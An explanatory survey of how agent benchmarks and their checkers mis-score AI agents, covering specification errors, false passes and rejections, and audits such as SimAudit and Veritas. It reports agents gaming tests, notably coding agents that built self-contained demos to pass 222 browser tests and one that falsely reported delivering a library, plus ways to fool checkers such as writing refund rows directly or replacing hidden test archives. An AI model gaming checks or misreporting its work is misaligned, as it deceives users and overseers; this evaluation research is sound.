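R(s; x) is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In *Conservative agency via attainable utility preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) replaced the states with a set of arbitrary goals. Their measure adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each goal, counting increases and decreases alike. With the step-by-step baseline, agents using either measure avoided the sushi and vase problems. All these tests used tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that calculating exact relative reachability takes too much computation in anything more complex.

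A checker that compares S0 with S1 also uses the start state as its baseline. In a live shop, it would attribute every order customers placed during the run to the agent, so the auditor would need to know who made each change.

Side-effect penalties also don't account for whether the user would mind a change. Relative reachability, in the version that ignores how long a repair would take, penalises only what the agent can't undo. It would not penalise the altered address in run D, because the agent could change it back, even though the parcel might already be on its way to the wrong house.

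## When the specification is wrong or becomes the agent's target

The four checks on the refund task all compare a run with something a person wrote beforehand, and that person can be wrong. Suppose the customer of order 102 used a voucher and paid only $35 of the $40 price. The shop wants to return what the customer paid, but the specification requires a $40 refund. Because of this one wrong number, the audit wrongly fails an agent that notices the voucher and refunds $35, and wrongly passes run A, which gives away $5.

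A specification can also become a poor guide once an agent aims to satisfy it. The two goal assertions check for a status and a refund row because these normally appear only when the customer gets the money. An agent that knows what the checker reads could write both directly into the database without contacting the payment provider.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two requirements for a test of an agent. It has outcome validity if the verdict correctly shows whether the agent succeeded at the task. It has task validity if agents succeed exactly when they have the ability the test should measure. With C for that ability, W for a successful outcome and V for the verdict:

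task validity: C ⇔ W

outcome validity: W ⇔ V = pass

Outcome validity therefore requires the specification Q to be both necessary and sufficient for W, and the checker to apply it correctly.

A test can fail on task validity even when its verdicts are defensible. Some tasks in tau-bench ask for something the company's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies passed all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set, and scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. The database is correct after such a run, but the pass doesn't show that the agent knows the ticket rules. This is a serious problem for a company that uses pass rates to choose an agent, though it matters little to one that only wants to know whether a forbidden refund went out.

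The successor benchmark, tau2-bench, has the same weakness. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a ByteDance system that writes checkers automatically, tested tau2-bench's official checker on 146 airline and banking tasks. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of them.

Of the ten popular benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. Some specifications were correct when written but later became outdated. In OSWorld, changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, making one agent's score on that part of the benchmark 28 percentage points too low.

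### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real repairs to open-source Python projects. An agent gets the old code and a description of a fault, and must fix the fault. The specification is a set of tests that the agent can't see. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix, and others check that existing functions still work. The tests come from the developers' own repair, so they may require details of that repair that aren't in the description.

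OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. These problems had passed an earlier review in 2024, in which three experts examined each of 1,699 candidates before OpenAI selected the 500.

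The sample contained only problems that a model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left 19% unsolved, so much of that gap may have come from the tests. OpenAI sells models that this benchmark ranks, so the finding excuses some of its own models' failures. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found the opposite error, tests that accept wrong repairs, in 26 of the 500 problems.

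In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a screen. They examined 150 published runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven the task was impossible or something outside the agent's control had blocked it.

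| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False rejections | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book but was still marked wrong, because the checker compared its answer with fixed text.

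To reach these labels, Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet independently judge every run using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause, without seeing the models' answers. A majority vote settled the remaining disagreements. On those 104 runs, individual annotators called between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. The 95% interval for the overall rate, 10.4% to 22.0%, accounts only for sample size, not for this disagreement between annotators.

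If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and 10.7% of its failures are false rejections, it succeeded on about 64. This estimate holds only if none of the passes are false, which Dong and colleagues couldn't check because they sampled only failures. They found no wrong verdicts among the WorkArena failures they sampled, but Abrich got the same benchmark's checkers to wrongly pass runs that had filled in an extra field.

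Sometimes an author has a reason to make a check too strict. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, warns that contributors may design checks to keep pass rates low, so that even an expert's correct solution fails. Contributors and reviewers reread its agents' runs and found that 9 of 168 had been wrongly marked as failures. Other checks enforce a format the task never specified. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a manual audit of 20 randomly chosen test environments found that six had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. Some of these checks compared the output byte by byte, so an extra space could fail a correct answer.

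### Audits that look for both errors

Zhang and colleagues audited the checkers of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark where frontier agents score below 1% on the hardest tasks. They covered the 82 public tasks that can run without a screen, and looked for checkers that accept wrong work or reject correct work. A language model read about 43,000 lines of checker code and reported 723 suspected defects. A second model then tried to refute each report, using only the report and the code. Any doubt counted as a refutation, and 158 reports survived.

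A plausible reading of the code can be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues turned 70 of the reports into solutions and ran the official checker on them. A report counted as confirmed only if the checker gave the predicted wrong score. The tests confirmed 36 reports and refuted two. One test failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the benchmark's reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' machines.

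The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. On each of these, the checker accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. For example, one task requires the agent to assign transactions to customers, but the checker compares only five totals, so it gives full marks to a solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another checker gives zero to standard commands for a widely used job scheduler. Among the 158 surviving reports, 91 described a checker that was too lenient and 29 described one that was too strict. The count of 27 excludes defects that the researchers couldn't test, so the true number may be higher. The count also doesn't measure how often real agents produce solutions that exploit these defects.

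Checkers for simulated robots have similar problems, even though they can read the exact position of every object. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited three robot benchmarks with a system called SimAudit. In one task, a robot has to place an object on a stand. The checker passes the run if the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the software has commanded both the robot's hands to open. It doesn't test the object's height or whether it touches the stand.

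SimAudit had the robot pick up a computer mouse, carry it over the stand and raise it. The software then sent the command to open the gripper. At the next simulation step, the checker reported success, although the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. The checker had used the command as evidence that the gripper had released the mouse, much as an agent in the shop might treat an "OK" as evidence of a refund.

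The audit of each task had four stages:

1. A language model described what the instruction requires and, separately, what the code accepts.
2. It proposed up to four states in which the two would disagree.
3. It wrote a program to produce each state in the simulator and ran the unmodified checker.
4. A different model, which never saw the code, judged pictures of the scene against the instruction.

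Across 142 tasks, the system proposed 568 states, and in 183 of them the checker gave the predicted verdict. The fourth stage rejected about two-thirds of these, some because they could arise only if the program moved an object by impossible means. After Song and colleagues merged duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. The annotators found no genuine defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases.

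| Cause of the defect | False passes | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a condition in the instruction | 17 | 0 |
| Adds a condition the instruction doesn't contain | 0 | 15 |
| Reads a substitute for the physical state | 10 | 6 |
| Accepts too large an area | 10 | 0 |
| Decides before the objects settle | 3 | 0 |

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and rescored the same runs of existing robot-control models. The overall rankings stayed the same, but up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts changed, and the share was far higher on some tasks. On a task to ring a bell, one model's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because it usually stopped above the bell without touching it. Scores on RoboDojo, one of the benchmarks, rose after the repair because its checkers had mostly been too strict.

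### Why a second checker can repeat the mistake

If one checker may be wrong, the shop could have another programmer write a second one and compare their verdicts. This is the idea behind the pseudo-oracle of Davis and Weyuker. It helps with programming errors, but if both programmers work from the same specification, both checkers will contain its mistakes. Let s be the probability that the specification gives the wrong answer for a run, and e the probability that a programming error causes a wrong verdict when the specification is right. If the programming errors are independent, and every checker repeats the specification's error, the probability that n checkers are all wrong is:

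s + (1 − s)eⁿ

If the specification is wrong in 5% of runs and each checker independently makes mistakes in 5%, a single checker is wrong in 9.8% of runs, two are both wrong in 5.2%, and three are all wrong in 5.0%. Adding more checkers can't bring the rate below 5%, because they all use the same specification. They also agree whenever it is wrong, so no disagreement prompts anyone to investigate.

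Even the independence of programming errors is doubtful. In a 1986 experiment to test it, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers at two universities separately write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran the programs on a million test inputs. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independent errors would explain. An error in the specification is worse than these programming errors, because even a programmer who makes no mistakes will reproduce it.

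A reference solution has the same limitation. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply a written policy, identified some errors that occurred both when the reference answers were generated and when they were replayed. One of Chen's controls requires the reference solution to pass. In tau-bench, the expected state S* comes from that same solution, so the control still succeeds if the solution's author misread the refund policy.

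The agent and the grader can also rely on the same evidence. In MedAgentBench, a benchmark for clinical tasks, a tool reports that it has written a record when it has written nothing. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the grader uses the tool's message as its evidence, so the missing record can't be detected from inside the benchmark.

A useful second check therefore has to start from the request itself. SimAudit's reviewer could recognise the mouse as a mistake because it had the instruction and the pictures but not the checker's code. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a checker that explores the agent's environment instead of applying the benchmark's script. On OSWorld, this checker passed 28 runs that the official script had failed. *VeriCUA* attributes about 18 of these disagreements to errors in the script.

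But the new checker may be the one that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues generated checkers from task descriptions alone for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and these accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmark's official checkers more often made the opposite error of accepting incorrect solutions. When two checkers disagree, a person has to look at the run and decide what the request meant.

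Contradictions within a specification are easier to find, because nobody has to know what the author wanted. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software with mathematical proofs of correctness, accepts a proof that the requirements are impossible to meet. Each requirement in a set 𝒮 may be achievable separately although no program p satisfies them all:

for every S ∈ 𝒮 there is a p with S(p), but there is no p with S(p) for every S ∈ 𝒮

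In the shop, one clause might require order 102 to have the status "refunded" while another requires every order to keep its status. A program can detect this conflict before any agent runs. It can't detect the wrong refund amount in the voucher example, because an agent can meet that requirement by issuing $40.

### What coding agents built when they could run the tests

In all these audits, the specification was wrong or incomplete regardless of what the agent knew about it. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied what happens when agents can run a sound set of tests as they work. They gave two coding agents an interactive data table written with React, a framework for web interfaces, and asked them to rebuild it in Angular, another such framework. The result had to be a reusable library, which other programmers could include in their own applications. The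 instructions explicitly ruled out a single demonstration program.

The check was a set of 222 browser tests that compare the new table's behaviour with the original's. The original passes all of them. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests operate a small demo application that is supposed to use the library.

Both agents were versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with GPT-5.5. Each worked under three conditions, three times per condition, for 18 runs in total:

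- It had no access to the tests.
- It could run the tests, but its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- It could run the tests, and its instructions omitted that warning and some other guidance.

When an agent ran the tests, it saw their names and which ones passed, but never their code.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the demo used the library for four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and navigating by keyboard. In some runs the library contained a function, but the demo had its own copy and never called the library's. In others the function existed only in the demo. The last column of the table counts the runs in which either happened for at least one function.

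| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| With the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| With the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

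Without the tests, both agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. The tests they wrote themselves didn't cover using the table in a browser. With the tests, nearly every score was perfect or one short of it, but in 7 of the 12 runs the demo implemented some of what the library should have. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The agent reported that it had implemented the table, including sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests had passed.

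To confirm that the functions were unused, Ma and colleagues replaced each one with code that does nothing and reran its tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library that its demo did use made 12 of the 29 fail.

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 fits the pattern, because the agent could have run the tests but never did, and it delivered a real but incomplete library like those from the runs without access. Among the Claude runs, all three without access included the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 files of the agent's own tests. None of the six with access included either, even when they kept a working library.

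None of the agents tampered with the tests or read the test code, and every demo that passed behaved like the original table. The tests gave correct results, but they covered only part of what the user had requested.

The study is small, with one programming task and three runs per combination. If access had made no difference, there would be about a 2.5% chance that all seven affected runs were among the 12 with access. The design also explains some of the contrast. Agents without access never built a demo, so they had nowhere to put a competing copy of a function, and the researchers had to write the demos for those libraries themselves. The last two conditions differ in several instructions, so the effect of the warning alone is unclear. Ma and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, claim to have shown that this behaviour exists and leave open how common it is.

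### Hiding, changing and withholding checks

Hiding the tests kept the score informative. When the agents had no access to the tests, the researchers could tell from a score of 165 roughly how much of the table's behaviour the library provided, but when the agents had access, even a score of 222 didn't show that a library existed. However, the agents that could see the results built tables that behaved much more like the original.

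Hiding the tests also doesn't correct a bad specification. The tests in SWE-bench Verified are hidden too, and an agent can't meet a requirement it has no way of knowing. Dong and colleagues recommend that a checker test exactly what the task states. A task author can follow this rule and still hide the test code. In the refund task, the agent has to know that the customer of order 102 should get a refund, but not which records the checker will read.

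Hidden tests also need protection. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's own machine. An agent could replace the files in the archive without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

The author can also change the details of a task from run to run. For example, one refund task might concern order 102 and another order 317, with a different price. Dong and colleagues suggest varying file names, layouts and data to counter memorisation, though they ran no agents to test this. Such changes should stop an agent from reusing a remembered answer, but they wouldn't have prevented the missing libraries, because an agent can build a self-contained demo for any table. Changing a task can also introduce errors. In *ProbeAgent*, 2.2% of 222 altered tasks no longer had the same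 correct answer as the original.

A third option is to let the agent see some checks and withhold others. Although Ma and colleagues didn't set out to test this, their inspection of the libraries worked as a withheld check. All 11 runs in which an agent used the 222 browser tests scored at least 221, but only four passed the inspection. Withholding some of the browser tests would probably have revealed much less, because the demos did behave correctly. The withheld check has to cover a requirement that the visible ones miss.

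Withheld checks lose their value if developers keep adjusting an agent until it passes them. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by designing their checker-writing system on tasks from tau2-bench and SWE-bench Verified, then freezing its main components before they added two other benchmarks. They measured agreement with the official verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system led its best competitor by 0.06 and 0.03 on the first two benchmarks and by 0.08 and 0.07 on the new ones. This suggests the improvement wasn't specific to the tasks they used to design the system, although they ran each comparison only once.

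For the shop, the payment provider's ledger would make a good withheld check. An agent that wrote the status and the refund row directly would also pass more assertions about those two tables, but the ledger would show that no money had moved.
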